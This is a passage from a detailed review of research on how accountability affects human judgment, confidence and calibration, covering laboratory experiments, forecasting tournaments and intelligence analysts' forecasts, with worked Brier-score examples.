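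Complex thinking helped or harmed students' predictions depending on what the file contained. Among students who read irrelevant details about Robert, the more complex thinkers made more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46). Among those who read extra useful facts that agreed, the more complex thinkers tended to make more extreme predictions, but the correlation (0.25) was not statistically significant. Adjusting for complexity weakened the extra dilution among accountable students but did not remove it, so complex thinking is at most part of the explanation.

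The confidence ratings look more like ordinary caution. Accountable students were slightly less confident than anonymous ones in their predictions about Robert (4.39 vs. 4.71) and David (4.42 vs. 4.71, a borderline difference). For Robert, the researchers found no reliable sign that this gap depended on what the students had read. Perhaps the expected interview changed what students thought of Robert and, separately, made them more cautious in rating their confidence.

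Tetlock and Boettger admit that using the irrelevant details may not have been foolish. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people in conversation normally say things relevant to the subject. A student could reasonably assume that a researcher who mentions tennis has a reason for it, especially if the researcher is about to ask which information the student used. The instructions said that the information might not be useful and that students with nothing to go on should predict 3.0, but students may still have assumed out of habit that the details were relevant. Tetlock and Boettger suggest that the effect would disappear if the details were too absurd for anyone to connect to grades, such as methane storms on Jupiter.

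### How moderation can look like good calibration

Tetlock and Boettger believe the same kind of thinking reduced overconfidence in the personality experiment and produced underconfidence in theirs. It can be difficult to tell a real improvement from dilution by looking only at average confidence.

Suppose 40 students all study 31 hours a week, and 30 of them get above-average grades. Half of their files mention only the study hours, and the other half also contain details unrelated to grades, so 15 of the 20 students in each half do well. One judge ignores the details and gives every student a 90% chance of above-average grades. Another is swayed by the details and says 90% for the files without them but only 60% for the files with them.

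| Judge | Short files | Long files | Average confidence | Share who did well | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the details | 90% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 0.21 |
| Swayed by the details | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 0.21 |

The judge who is swayed by tennis appears perfectly calibrated because average confidence matches the share of students who did well, but the judge's Brier score is no better. The judge is 15 points too confident about the short files and 15 points too doubtful about the long ones, and these errors cancel out in the average. Researchers can detect them by checking each level of stated confidence separately, or by checking accuracy. This objection is weaker for the personality experiment because participants with early notice also predicted more accurately, which moderation alone would not explain.

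### Clinical predictions with strong and weak clues

Ruscio tested accountability on real cases that contained both strong and weak clues. He recruited 112 undergraduates and analysed data from 106. The participants saw psychological test scores for 100 men from a study at a veterans' hospital in Boston, and predicted how antisocial each man was on a scale from 0 to 19. Everyone saw two scores that predicted antisocial behaviour moderately well. Some saw only these, while others also saw two more good predictors, three weak ones or six weak ones. Ruscio told them which predictors were good and which were weak. Half of the participants expected to justify their strategy to other participants in a recorded discussion, which did take place.

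For each man, participants gave a best guess and a range that they were 75% sure contained the true score. A well-calibrated person's ranges would have contained it in about 75 of the 100 cases. The median participant's ranges contained it 38% of the time, and the best participant's 62%. The typical range was 3.3 points wide, compared with 9.8 points for ranges calculated from a statistical formula. The width of participants' ranges had almost no relation to the size of their errors, so they were also poor at judging which of their guesses were less accurate.

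Accountability brought the ranges closer to the 75% target, but only for participants who saw only good predictors. It did not make anyone's predictions more accurate, and accountable participants weighed the test scores the same way as the others. They probably just drew wider ranges around much the same guesses, reporting the same judgment more cautiously. But that caution should also have helped the participants who saw weak predictors, and Ruscio's data do not show why it didn't. His participants had to justify their strategy rather than their results, a distinction that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates studied directly.

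Weak predictors made predictions less accurate. The average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.42 among people who saw only good predictors and 0.34 among those who also saw weak ones. Accountability didn't make this worse, although the dilution experiment suggests it should have. This may be because participants knew which scores were weak and had no reason to suspect that the researcher wanted them to rely on those scores. That fits the idea that the students who judged Robert were following the rules of conversation. Despite the warning, 19 of the 53 participants who saw weak predictors came closest to giving all the scores equal weight.

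Ruscio used a questionnaire to measure how much people enjoy hard thinking. Those who enjoyed it more were more accurate with three weak predictors but less accurate with six, a pattern that resembles the earlier results on complexity. They seem to have sorted the evidence better when there were few predictors and tried to use too much of it when there were many.

Ruscio also found that people whose predictions were moderately diluted were the most accurate. He suggests that dilution, by pulling predictions towards the average, partly corrected another error, the tendency to make extreme predictions from weak evidence. His measure of accuracy doesn't quite support this, because it was a correlation, and shrinking all of someone's predictions towards the average by the same proportion leaves a correlation unchanged. Something else about the moderate predictors may have made them more accurate.

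### Grading one's own essay

People are less neutral about their own work than about a stranger's test answers. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002), students wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars (in later experiments, Saturn) and then graded it themselves. After writing but before grading, some learned that they would have to defend their grades to a graduate student. In the first experiment, with 77 students, those who expected to defend their grades gave themselves 6.31 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.82 for the others. Accountable students also graded themselves lower in all three later experiments.

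To find out why, the researchers first tested whether the students were simply deferring to an expert. They described Becker to some of the 82 students in the next experiment as a star doctoral student in logic and English composition, and to others as a high-school senior. Students graded themselves more strictly when Becker was the expert, but having to defend their grades lowered them in both cases. On an 11-point scale, students who had to defend their grades averaged 7.71, and those who didn't averaged 9.43.

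In an experiment with 150 students, those who had to justify their grades in writing without giving their names averaged 7.94, which did not differ significantly from the 8.27 of students who owed no explanation. Students who had to justify their grades under their own names averaged 7.21. Being identifiable therefore seems to have mattered more than having to give reasons. The comparison is imperfect because only 28 of 49 unnamed students believed they would have to justify their grades, compared with 40 of 45 named ones. When the researchers adjusted for this, the grades still differed between the conditions.

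A final experiment with 115 students varied Becker's manner. Students who expected to defend their grades to a harsh, judgmental Becker averaged 6.37, while those who expected a relaxed and accepting one averaged 7.78. Students who knew that a harsh Becker would read their work but did not have to defend it averaged 8.08. Sedikides and colleagues conclude that identifiable people expect someone to evaluate them, start thinking about their weaknesses and give themselves lower grades. The step about weaknesses is the least secure, because the researchers asked about it only after the students had graded their essays, and the answers did not show the same combined effect of accountability and a harsh reader as the grades did.

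No independent grader assessed the essays, so the lower grades may have been more realistic or too harsh. Sedikides and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate a real change of opinion from public modesty. Modesty seems somewhat more likely, given the results for the unnamed students. They also had to find reasons for their grades, and if doing so had exposed faults in the essay, their grades should have dropped clearly too.

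The students in the study by Sedikides and colleagues learned about Becker after writing their essays, and they still gave themselves lower grades. Learning of the audience late made no difference for people predicting a stranger's answers. Students can lower their own grades without rereading their essays because they usually remember where the essays were weak. Sedikides and colleagues did not test telling students about the audience after they had settled on a grade, but they suspect students would then defend that grade.

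## Explaining how a judgment was made: lower confidence without better accuracy

*Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) compared process accountability, the kind Ruscio's participants had faced, with outcome accountability. In three experiments, people judged how likely a person was to hold a given attitude.

Process accountability led people to use more of the information they had. This helped when the information was relevant but not when it was irrelevant, much like careful reading in the experiment on Robert's grades. But people don't seem to have looked at more information. Sluga points out that the researchers found no difference between the two forms of accountability in how many clues people inspected per judgment.

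Outcome accountability made people's judgments noisier, which can make them less accurate without changing their average confidence. Suppose 70% of the people in a set hold the attitude. A judge who says 70% every time gets a Brier score of 0.21. A judge who randomly says 90% half the time and 50% the other half has the same average confidence but gets a score of 0.25, which is worse.

### Better numbers and better sorting

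In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report that process accountability improved calibration in the first experiment and discrimination in the second, but did not affect accuracy. Sluga describes the same work as showing more accurate judgments under process accountability. The summaries are compatible because Sluga is comparing process with outcome accountability, while Hoffmann and colleagues are describing the comparison with people who were not accountable.

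Calibration and discrimination can improve separately. Suppose half of 20 people hold the attitude. A judge sorts the 20 into ten who probably hold it and ten who probably don't, and gives everyone within each group the same probability of holding it.

| Judge | Stated probabilities | Holders among the "probable" ten | Holders among the other ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% and 20% | 6 | 4 | 0.28 |
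| Better calibrated | 60% and 40% | 6 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Better at discriminating | 90% and 10% | 7 | 3 | 0.25 |

The score here is 0.25, plus the squared gap between the stated probability and the true share in each group, minus the squared distance of that share from 50%. The starting score is 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.01. The better calibrated judge sorts people as before but states less extreme probabilities, which removes the 0.04. The judge who discriminates better is still 20 points too extreme but sorts people more accurately, which raises the last term from 0.01 to 0.04.

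Better calibration may therefore reflect only a change in what people report. Better discrimination is stronger evidence that their judgments changed, although people might also discriminate better just by translating the same hunches into numbers more consistently.

Sluga gives some reasons for repeating these experiments. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates promised money to the five most accurate people in the outcome group. A decent score outside the top five paid no more than a terrible one, so participants may have gambled on extreme answers, which would look like noise. The researchers also excluded comparatively many people from the outcome group for failing a check on the instructions, and those who remained may not have been comparable with the other groups.

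### Judging toxic bugs

The benefit of process accountability may depend on how people solve the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people learned to predict a number from several clues. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability when the clues' effects simply added together, but not in more complex tasks, where one clue's effect could depend on another. The researchers proposed that process accountability improves the deliberate weighing of clues but not judgments made by recalling similar cases.

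Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that having to explain a judgment might even make it worse, by pushing people towards explicit rules in tasks that they solve better from memory. Earlier research by DeCaro and colleagues gave them some reason to think so, because videotaping people had hurt their learning of categories that don't follow a simple rule, but not of categories that do.

To test this, they invented bugs that differed in leg length, antenna length, wing length and number of spots on their backs. These four features, *a* to *d*, each had a value from 0 to 5. Participants estimated each bug's toxicity on a scale from 0 to 50 milligrams per litre. In Experiment 2, toxicity was 4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d*. In Experiment 1, it was (4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d* + 2*abc* + *bcd*) / 8.5, so how much each feature mattered depended on the others.

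For example, two bugs might both have the highest value on *a* and *b*, but one has a 0 on *c* and a 1 on *d*, and the other has a 4 on *c* and a 0 on *d*. Their toxicities are 36 and 43 under the simple rule, and 4 and 29 under the complex rule. Under the complex rule, someone who adds up the features will get the first bug badly wrong, while someone who remembers a similar bug may do well.

The 144 participants in Experiment 1 judged 25 bugs ten times each. After every judgment they rated their confidence and then saw the correct answer. Participants in one group also had to explain 20 of their 250 judgments in writing, two in each of the ten rounds. They knew from the start that they would have to explain some judgments, so they were under predecisional accountability for the task as a whole, but they learned which judgments to explain only after entering their numerical answer.

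Participants wrote their explanations for another person, who would see the bug and the explanation and try to reach the same judgment. The closer this person came, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group gave no explanations but, on 20 trials, entered how much toxin each feature contributed. A third group did neither. In Experiment 2, half of the 110 participants explained 20 judgments and the other half explained none.

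All the groups learned the task about equally well. At the end, participants judged 15 new bugs without feedback or explanations. In Experiment 1, the average error was 6.2 for those who had explained their judgments, 5.7 for those who had split them up and 5.5 for the rest. The data were between five and six times as likely if the conditions made no difference as if they did. In Experiment 2, the average error was 6.2 with explanations and 5.8 without, and the data were about eleven times as likely if explaining did not improve accuracy as if it did.

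Hoffmann and colleagues also classified participants by whether their answers looked more like weighing features or remembering earlier bugs. In Experiment 1, 24 of the 49 explainers seemed to be weighing features, compared with 21 of the 48 people who neither explained nor split up their judgments. In Experiment 2, where weighing was the better method, 43 of 55 explainers did so, compared with 48 of 55 in the other group. Having to explain did not make people switch to weighing features in either task.

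### A small drop that lasted one trial

Participants rated their confidence by entering how far they thought their answer might be from the truth, so a higher number means less confidence. Someone who estimated a toxicity of 17 but thought it could be anything from 15 to 19 would enter 2.

Some bugs were harder than others, so the researchers converted each rating into the number of standard deviations it was above or below the average for that bug. The table shows results for the trials on which participants gave an explanation and for the trials just before and after. For participants who gave no explanations, the researchers used randomly chosen trials.

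| Group | Trial before | Chosen trial | Trial after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, explained | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Experiment 1, split into parts | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Experiment 1, neither | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Experiment 2, explained | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Experiment 2, no explanation | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Explaining a judgment raised the error people expected in it by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the trial before. On the next trial, the expected error returned to normal. On trials they didn't explain, the explainers were not clearly less confident than the other participants.

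Hoffmann and colleagues had not predicted anything about confidence and ran this analysis only after finding no effect on accuracy. Exploratory analyses like this can easily produce chance patterns, and in Experiment 1, one of their tests was inconclusive about whether the pattern differed between the groups. But the pattern was much clearer in Experiment 2, which had new participants in another country, so chance is not a very plausible explanation.

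Accuracy stayed the same on the explained trials, which is not very surprising because participants were asked to explain an answer only after entering it and could not revise it. Explaining could still have improved later judgments, or expecting to explain could have made people more careful throughout, but neither happened. The experiments could not show whether people would answer more accurately if they explained a judgment before settling on it.

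The additional doubt may have been justified in one experiment and not in the other. By the last round of Experiment 1, explainers expected to be off by 3.2 on average. Their actual error was 5.5, but this is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ordinary average would be about 4.4, so these participants were still too confident. The same calculation for Experiment 2 gives an actual error of about 4.2, which matches what the explainers expected. The error on the explained trials alone would settle the question, but Hoffmann and colleagues do not report it.

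### Why people doubted instead of defending

People who have taken a position and expect to defend it usually engage in defensive bolstering. The bug judges had also committed to an answer before they had to explain it, but they became less sure of it.

One difference is that the explainers had no public position to protect, whereas the students in the 1989 experiment expected to discuss ratings that their partner would have in hand. The explainers' reader would never see their number, and under the instructions, revealing it barred them from the lottery. A persuasive case would not have helped them either, because they could win only if a stranger could follow their steps. This explanation is plausible, but the data cannot be used to test it because all the explainers in both experiments kept their numbers hidden.

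Immediate feedback may also have discouraged bolstering, because participants had little reason to talk themselves into an answer when they were about to see the correct one. But feedback followed every trial, so it can't be the reason confidence was lower on the explained trials. It may be why confidence recovered so quickly, since participants saw how well they had done before moving on to the next bug. Testing this would require asking for explanations without giving feedback, and the final test in these experiments included neither explanations nor feedback.

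The third possible reason for the lower confidence is that people found their judgments hard to put into words and took this as a sign that the judgments were shaky. Their explanations did lack detail. Participants in Experiment 2 mentioned three of the four features on average. Most seemed to be weighing features, but they said how important the features were in only 15% of the explanations that raters checked, and described a calculation in 8%. In Experiment 1, the figures were 9% and 1%.

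Participants who split their judgments into parts also had to stop and analyse an answer they had just given, and their confidence did not change. Pausing or taking a judgment apart is therefore not enough to lower confidence. But filling in four boxes is much easier than writing instructions for a stranger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of struggling to find words from the effect of expecting someone to read them.

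Confidence fell by about the same amount in both experiments, even though about half the explainers in Experiment 1 relied on memories of earlier bugs and fewer than a fifth did in Experiment 2. If the drop happened specifically because such memories are hard to describe, it should have been larger in Experiment 1. A better test would check whether people who wrote the poorest explanations lost the most confidence, but Hoffmann and colleagues report only that explanation quality was unrelated to accuracy.

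Participants' doubt was probably genuine. The reader received the bug and the explanation but not the confidence rating, so participants couldn't use the rating to appear modest to the reader. They might still have wanted to appear modest to the experimenters, but they had the same reason to do so on the trials they didn't explain.

### Does outcome accountability do the harm?

Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit from process accountability in a simple task, whereas de Langhe and colleagues had found one in the same kind of task. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest the results differ because the earlier studies compared process accountability with outcome accountability. If answering for results makes people perform worse, those who answer for their reasoning will look better by comparison, even if process accountability hasn't improved their performance.

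The experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates fit this idea, since outcome accountability added noise and process accountability did not make people more accurate than the unaccountable group. But the idea cannot explain every benefit of having to justify a judgment. In Tetlock and Kim's personality task, people told early that they would have to justify their judgments did better than anonymous participants, and no group was accountable only for its results. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves cite work by Ashton in which giving reasons improved accuracy even without social pressure.

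Their own experiments provide little evidence about whether outcome accountability does harm, because no group was accountable only for its results. They also paid all participants for accurate judgments, which they admit may have introduced some outcome accountability. The demand for explanations may have been too weak to produce a benefit, since participants explained only 8% of their judgments, to a reader they would never meet.

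Researchers disagree about why answering for results might be harmful. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that people find it stressful because results are partly out of their control. Sluga found only one study that had measured stress under both forms of accountability, and stress levels were about equal.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, suspect that the way experimenters speak to participants affects how they respond. People under process accountability have usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which suggests that their views matter, while people under outcome accountability have often been offered only a bonus. Even the difference between asking people to explain and telling them that they will be required to could have an effect.

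Patil and colleagues also object that laboratory process accountability is unusual because participants rarely know what their evaluator considers a good procedure. Employees usually know this, and can satisfy an evaluator by following the approved procedures, whether or not those procedures work well.

### Later tests

Sluga's 2021 dissertation includes a close replication of de Langhe and colleagues' simple task, at the same university and with the same instructions. Participants predicted the popularity of phones for elderly people from each phone's colour, size, shape and keyboard. Their chance of a bonus depended only on how well they could justify a prediction under process accountability, and only on accuracy under outcome accountability.

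People under process accountability again predicted somewhat better and reported thinking more analytically, but both effects were only about half as large as in the original study. The estimates were also so uncertain that they were compatible with both no effect and the original effect. Sluga added a version in which two of the four features had no bearing on popularity, and found no evidence that these useless features changed the effect of accountability, although the dilution experiment suggests they might make people who had to justify themselves do worse.

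In the last part of the task, participants stated how likely it was that each prediction was close to the truth. Process accountability did not improve their Brier scores, which were if anything slightly worse. This does not refute Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, because their participants were accountable for the probabilities themselves, while Sluga's were accountable for their popularity predictions and gave the probabilities in an extra question. People may take more care with their confidence ratings only when they are accountable for them.

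Sluga also tested puzzles that often require a sudden insight. In one, participants had to correct a false equation in Roman numerals by moving a single matchstick, such as turning IV = III + III into VI = III + III. Participants were held accountable for their process, their outcome, both or neither. The process and outcome groups did not reliably differ in how many puzzles they solved. But people in the process group, whose bonus depended entirely on describing their strategy, were more likely than those in any other group to give up on a puzzle early and enter no answer. A drawback of rewarding only the explanation is that people have little to gain from solving the puzzle.

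In another experiment, participants had to learn from feedback when to rely on past information. Those who were accountable for results made slightly more accurate decisions. Sluga had expected this in a version where the best strategy was to rely on the single most informative clue. But it also happened in a version that rewarded weighing all the clues, which should have favoured process accountability.

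Sluga concludes that the differences between the two kinds of accountability are small, variable and as likely to favour one as the other. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also included de Langhe and colleagues' task in a study and found no significant effect. Sluga suggests that earlier work may give a more favourable picture partly because researchers can set up each form of accountability in many ways and are more likely to publish the comparisons that succeed. Sluga therefore recommends searching for unpublished results, and perhaps a joint study in which many laboratories run the same comparison.

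## Forecasters and intelligence analysts judged on results

Most experiments that compare process and outcome accountability last a single session, so people judged on their results have little time to learn what produces good ones. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues gave participants ten months, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, volunteers estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could revise a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed.

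### What each group answered for

The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability or a combination of the two. Everyone first took a 90-minute online course, which taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened in the past. At the end of the course, before making any scored forecasts, they learned how the researchers would judge them.

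The researchers told the outcome group to be as accurate as possible, using any method they liked. These forecasters received a Brier score, the measure of squared error described earlier, each time one of their questions closed, about three times a month. They also saw how they ranked. The quality of their reasons did not affect their evaluation, so they were accountable only in the broad sense.

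The process group received a score out of 100 that did not include accuracy. Half of the score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted. For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated the group's written comments from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for good use of the course. The raters did not see who had written a comment or what probability went with it, so a forecaster could not improve the rating by choosing a more or less extreme probability. In the combined group, accuracy and process each counted for half of the evaluation.

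Chang and colleagues reprint their letter to process forecasters in an appendix. In it, they promised monthly feedback and examples of good comments, and said they would name the best performers "Super Process Analysts". They also warned that the ratings of comments were new and might not arrive until the end of the season. The letter opens with a statement that forecasters will be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, which contradicts the rest of it and may be a copying error. If the letter went out that way, some process forecasters may have believed that accuracy counted too, which would have made the groups more alike.

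### Accuracy and persuasion

The tournament's Brier score was the sum of the squared errors for every possible answer, so it ran from 0 to 2. A forecaster who said 50% on a yes-or-no question scored 0.5. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages.

| Group | Brier score of the averaged forecasts |
|---|---|
| Main experiment, outcome | 0.28 |
| Main experiment, combined | 0.30 |
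| Main experiment, process | 0.33 |
| Separate platform, outcome | 0.28 |
| Separate platform, not accountable | 0.41 |

The outcome group did better than the process group, and the combined group fell between them. The difference was much smaller for individual forecasters (about 0.02 points) than for the averages, and it was not significant when the researchers used absolute instead of squared errors.

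The unaccountable forecasters did far worse, but this is the weakest comparison in the study. They worked on a separate platform and received neither training nor feedback. Chang and colleagues describe random assignment on that platform but later write that forecasters were not randomly assigned to the unaccountable group and that the groups were not well matched. The lack of feedback might explain the gap, but the lack of training probably doesn't, because outcome forecasters who skipped the training scored 0.27, about the same as those who took it.

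Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The lead of its averaged forecasts also grew as each question approached its closing date. Chang and colleagues had thought that process accountability might help at first, because guidelines protect beginners from obvious mistakes, and would hold people back later, when they needed to experiment. The results supported the predicted later disadvantage more than the predicted early benefit.

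Feedback complicates this result too, because process forecasters learned how events turned out but did not get a breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. The outcome group may have improved because it saw its scores sooner rather than because it had to answer for them. The combined group also saw its accuracy scores and was about as accurate as the outcome group, which fits either explanation.

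Process accountability did make people better at sharing what they knew. In the researchers' illustration, a forecaster puts the chance of a no-fly zone over Syria at 15% and lists military, economic and political obstacles. A rater who reads the list lowers her estimate from 30% to 15%. No such zone came about, so her score on that question improves from 0.18 to about 0.05.

Comments from the process group led raters to change their forecasts more often, 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the combined group and 8.2% for the outcome group. Regardless of which group the comment came from, 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same. Raters also rated the process group's comments as more useful, largely because they were longer and used more ideas from the course.

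### What it costs to shade a forecast

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that holding people accountable for results made their judgments noisier. They compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a batter, which adds pressure but no guidance. The tournament forecasters, however, had guidance from the course and well over a hundred chances to see which of their methods worked. Chang and colleagues add that laboratory tasks usually have a known best procedure that people can follow to do well, but nobody has a complete procedure for predicting world politics.

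The scoring rule also gave forecasters a reason to report what they believed. A forecaster who thought an event was 80% likely had a reason to say 80% rather than 60%, even if her readers disliked strong claims.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 60% (shaded) | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

If the forecaster reports her true belief, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32, with each outcome weighted by the probability she gives it. Shading the forecast down worsens her score by 0.08 points on average, more than the gap between the outcome and process groups. Exaggerating to 95% would also worsen it, but by less.

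On a single question, however, shading can help her: if the event doesn't happen, she looks much better for having said 60% instead of 80%. She can expect to lose by it only over many questions, so one conspicuous forecast does little to encourage honesty. The penalty also rises with the square of the distance between the forecast she gives and the one she believes, so saying 75% instead of 80% worsens her score by only 0.005 points. A forecaster who trims every estimate slightly to avoid argument would hardly notice the difference in her score.

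People who control the questions can also game the scores. In their chapter on accountability systems, Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted shipments and payments between years to produce steady growth. Managers of analysts could similarly add easy predictions to the list or count a miss as "almost right". Tournament forecasters had fewer opportunities to do this because they did not write the questions.

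### Confidence over three years of tournaments

Chang and colleagues do not report whether accountability changed anyone's confidence. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers confidence in the three preceding seasons of the same project, using 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people on 344 questions. It defines a forecaster's confidence as the probability they gave to the answer they considered most likely. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. An earlier review, mostly of laboratory studies, had put typical overconfidence at 9 percentage points.

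Moore and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training warned against both overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a quiz in which people rated their confidence and then saw their results. The last column below differs slightly from the gap between the other two because of rounding.

| Condition | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
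|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training and teamwork reduced overconfidence in different ways. Trained forecasters stated about 1.5 points less confidence and were right slightly more often, so most of the improvement came from lower stated confidence. Team members were a little more confident than people working alone, but they were also about two points more accurate, which more than offset the extra confidence. The team effect on overconfidence is less certain, because the drop from 4.3 to 2.8 among untrained forecasters was not statistically significant.

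These results don't show whether accountability had an effect, because the researchers scored and ranked forecasters in all four conditions and had no unaccountable group for comparison. Moore and colleagues think it likely that forecasters felt accountable to the organisers and, in teams, to each other. But teammates also supply facts and arguments, which could improve accuracy even if nobody felt a need to justify themselves. The volunteers were also unusually well educated and keen, and the researchers admit they can't explain why even those who worked alone without training did so well.

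Repeated scoring did not eliminate every kind of overconfidence. Forecasters claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those were right, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Moore and colleagues liken the boldest early forecasts to a batter swinging for a home run. The leaderboard may have encouraged such forecasts, since a terrible score matters little to someone who cares only about coming first. People with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than newcomers, which weakens the idea that they learned good calibration from their scores.

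### Blame after the fact

Intelligence analysts rarely get regular scores and are more likely to hear about their accuracy when something has gone badly wrong. In 2011, Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, called the resulting swing between opposite errors "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed American agencies for missing the links between pieces of evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for seeing links that weren't there when the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction. An agency under attack for missing a threat starts to warn more readily, which leads to false alarms. Critics then attack it for the false alarms, so it warns less readily and eventually misses another threat.

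Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made on ambiguous evidence, to explain why this doesn't make analysts any better. An analyst might, for example, have to decide which of 200 authoritarian regimes are about to collapse. Half of them are, but stable and unstable regimes often look alike. The analyst gives each regime a danger score and issues a warning if the score passes a threshold. The numbers below are based on the assumption that the scores for stable and unstable regimes follow two overlapping bell curves.

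| Analyst | Collapses missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns readily, after being blamed for a miss | 7 | 50 | 57 |
| Middle threshold | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| Warns reluctantly, after being blamed for a false alarm | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Middle threshold, better at telling regimes apart | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The first three rows describe the same analyst with the same ability. Blame only shifts the analyst from one of these rows to another, trading one kind of error for the other. To reach the last row, the analyst needs better information or a better way of interpreting it.

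If a missed attack would be far worse than a false alarm, a low threshold may be justified even if it produces 50 false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers accept that an agency can reasonably set its threshold to suit what policymakers want, but they object that in practice the threshold follows the latest scandal. Analysts may also exaggerate the probability itself, calling an unlikely threat "likely" so that policymakers will take it seriously. Probability scoring would discourage this, because an analyst who believes 20% should say 20%. Elected officials should then decide whether that is enough to act on. They may dislike that responsibility, since they would have to state openly how much risk of an attack they are willing to accept.

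This argument is based on incentives rather than an experiment. Tetlock and Mellers stress that nobody knows how accurate the intelligence agencies are or how much more accurate they could be, and they describe nearly all their curves illustrating the possible gains as speculative.

### Wording that cannot turn out wrong

Analysts who expect blame whichever way they err can protect themselves by making predictions that nobody can check. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical report on North Korea's change of leader. It says that the country will quite likely carry on as before, but that the succession raises the possibility of a sharp turn towards either confrontation or conciliation, and that the risk of a coup is highest early on. The author can later claim to have predicted an attack on Seoul, economic reform, a coup or no change. Analysts can also protect themselves by adding conditions,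 as in a warning that China "might eventually" break up if its leaders manage badly and the world economy stalls. If China stays together, the analyst can say that the conditions were not met or that the breakup is still to come.

Unlike polite hedging, this kind of hedging is meant to stop anyone from working out later what the author predicted. It doesn't necessarily mean the author is unsure. Two analysts who privately put the chance of a coup at 10% and 70% could both sign the same sentence about North Korea.

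In 1951, an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to found modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the board responsible for the estimate what they had meant. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) reports that their answers ranged from odds of 1 to 4 (20%) to odds of 4 to 1 (80%). With no invasion, the first reading would earn an excellent score of 0.08 on the tournament's scale, and the second a very poor 1.28. Kent's colleagues do not seem to have been hiding anything, so vague wording can protect its authors even when they do not intend it to.

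According to Tetlock and Mellers, agencies also justify avoiding numbers by saying that numbers make estimates look too rigorous, that words convey uncertainty well enough, and that unique events have no probabilities. Tetlock and Mellers dismiss the first two reasons but take the third more seriously, since an event given a 90% chance can fail to happen without the forecast having been wrong. They answer that even if no single forecast proves anything, researchers can still score many of them together.

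### Canadian forecasts that were too cautious

One Canadian intelligence unit did attach numbers to its forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) analysed forecasts that 15 government analysts there, covering the Middle East and Africa, made between 2005 and 2011. Barnes directed the unit and had assigned a number to each verbal term, so that "almost certain" meant 90%. Outside experts judged whether the events had happened. Even so, about a third of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts could not be scored. Of these, 372 used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague for a number, and another 381 were too unclear for the experts to say whether they had come true.

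The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of the 1,514 forecasts in the final analysis. They were underconfident, with probabilities that were on average 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of this by replacing 75% with 90%, 90% with 100%, and so on. The margin of error around the 7.6 points is small, but the calculation seems to treat the forecasts as independent even though only 15 people wrote them.

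Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability may explain this caution. Analysts must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. Tetlock and Kim had shown in the laboratory that expecting to justify a judgment can reduce overconfidence. The analysts were also more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. In a 2014 article for Policy Options, Mandel more firmly attributed this extra caution to pressure to get such forecasts right.

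But all of these analysts were accountable, so the data cannot show what they would have written otherwise. Several other explanations are possible:

- Analysts seldom learned how their forecasts had turned out, so they may not have known how good they were.
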